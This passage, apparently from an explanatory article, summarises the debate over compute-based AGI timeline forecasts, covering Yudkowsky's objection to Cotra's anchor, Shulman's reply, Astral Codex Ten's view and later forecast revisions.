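Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarize his argument, AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, so AGI will use methods nobody can yet imagine. No amount of computation would have turned Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3, and he saw as little point in asking how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to reach AGI. He expected new methods to bring AGI sooner than Cotra forecast. Carl Shulman and others replied that researchers tend to find the best algorithms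 for a given amount of computation fairly soon after it becomes available, so progress still depends largely on the supply of computation.

Astral Codex Ten partly agrees with both Yudkowsky and Cotra. No change as large as Yudkowsky seemed to predict had occurred by 2026, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But he had also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. His expectation of an earlier date now looks better than Cotra's median. His objection is much stronger against the anchor as an estimate than as a ceiling, because a better method can only reduce the computation required. The ceiling is less secure if existing methods can't produce AGI at any scale and nobody finds better ones. Engineers would then have to rerun evolution, and the computation required would depend on how much of evolution's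 success was luck.

Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Hobbhahn had moved his to 2030 or earlier by the end of 2023. Very little of this spread comes from evolutionary evidence. Forecasters disagree about how long computation and algorithms can keep improving, how far AI will speed up its own development, and whether systems like today's can learn what they still lack.
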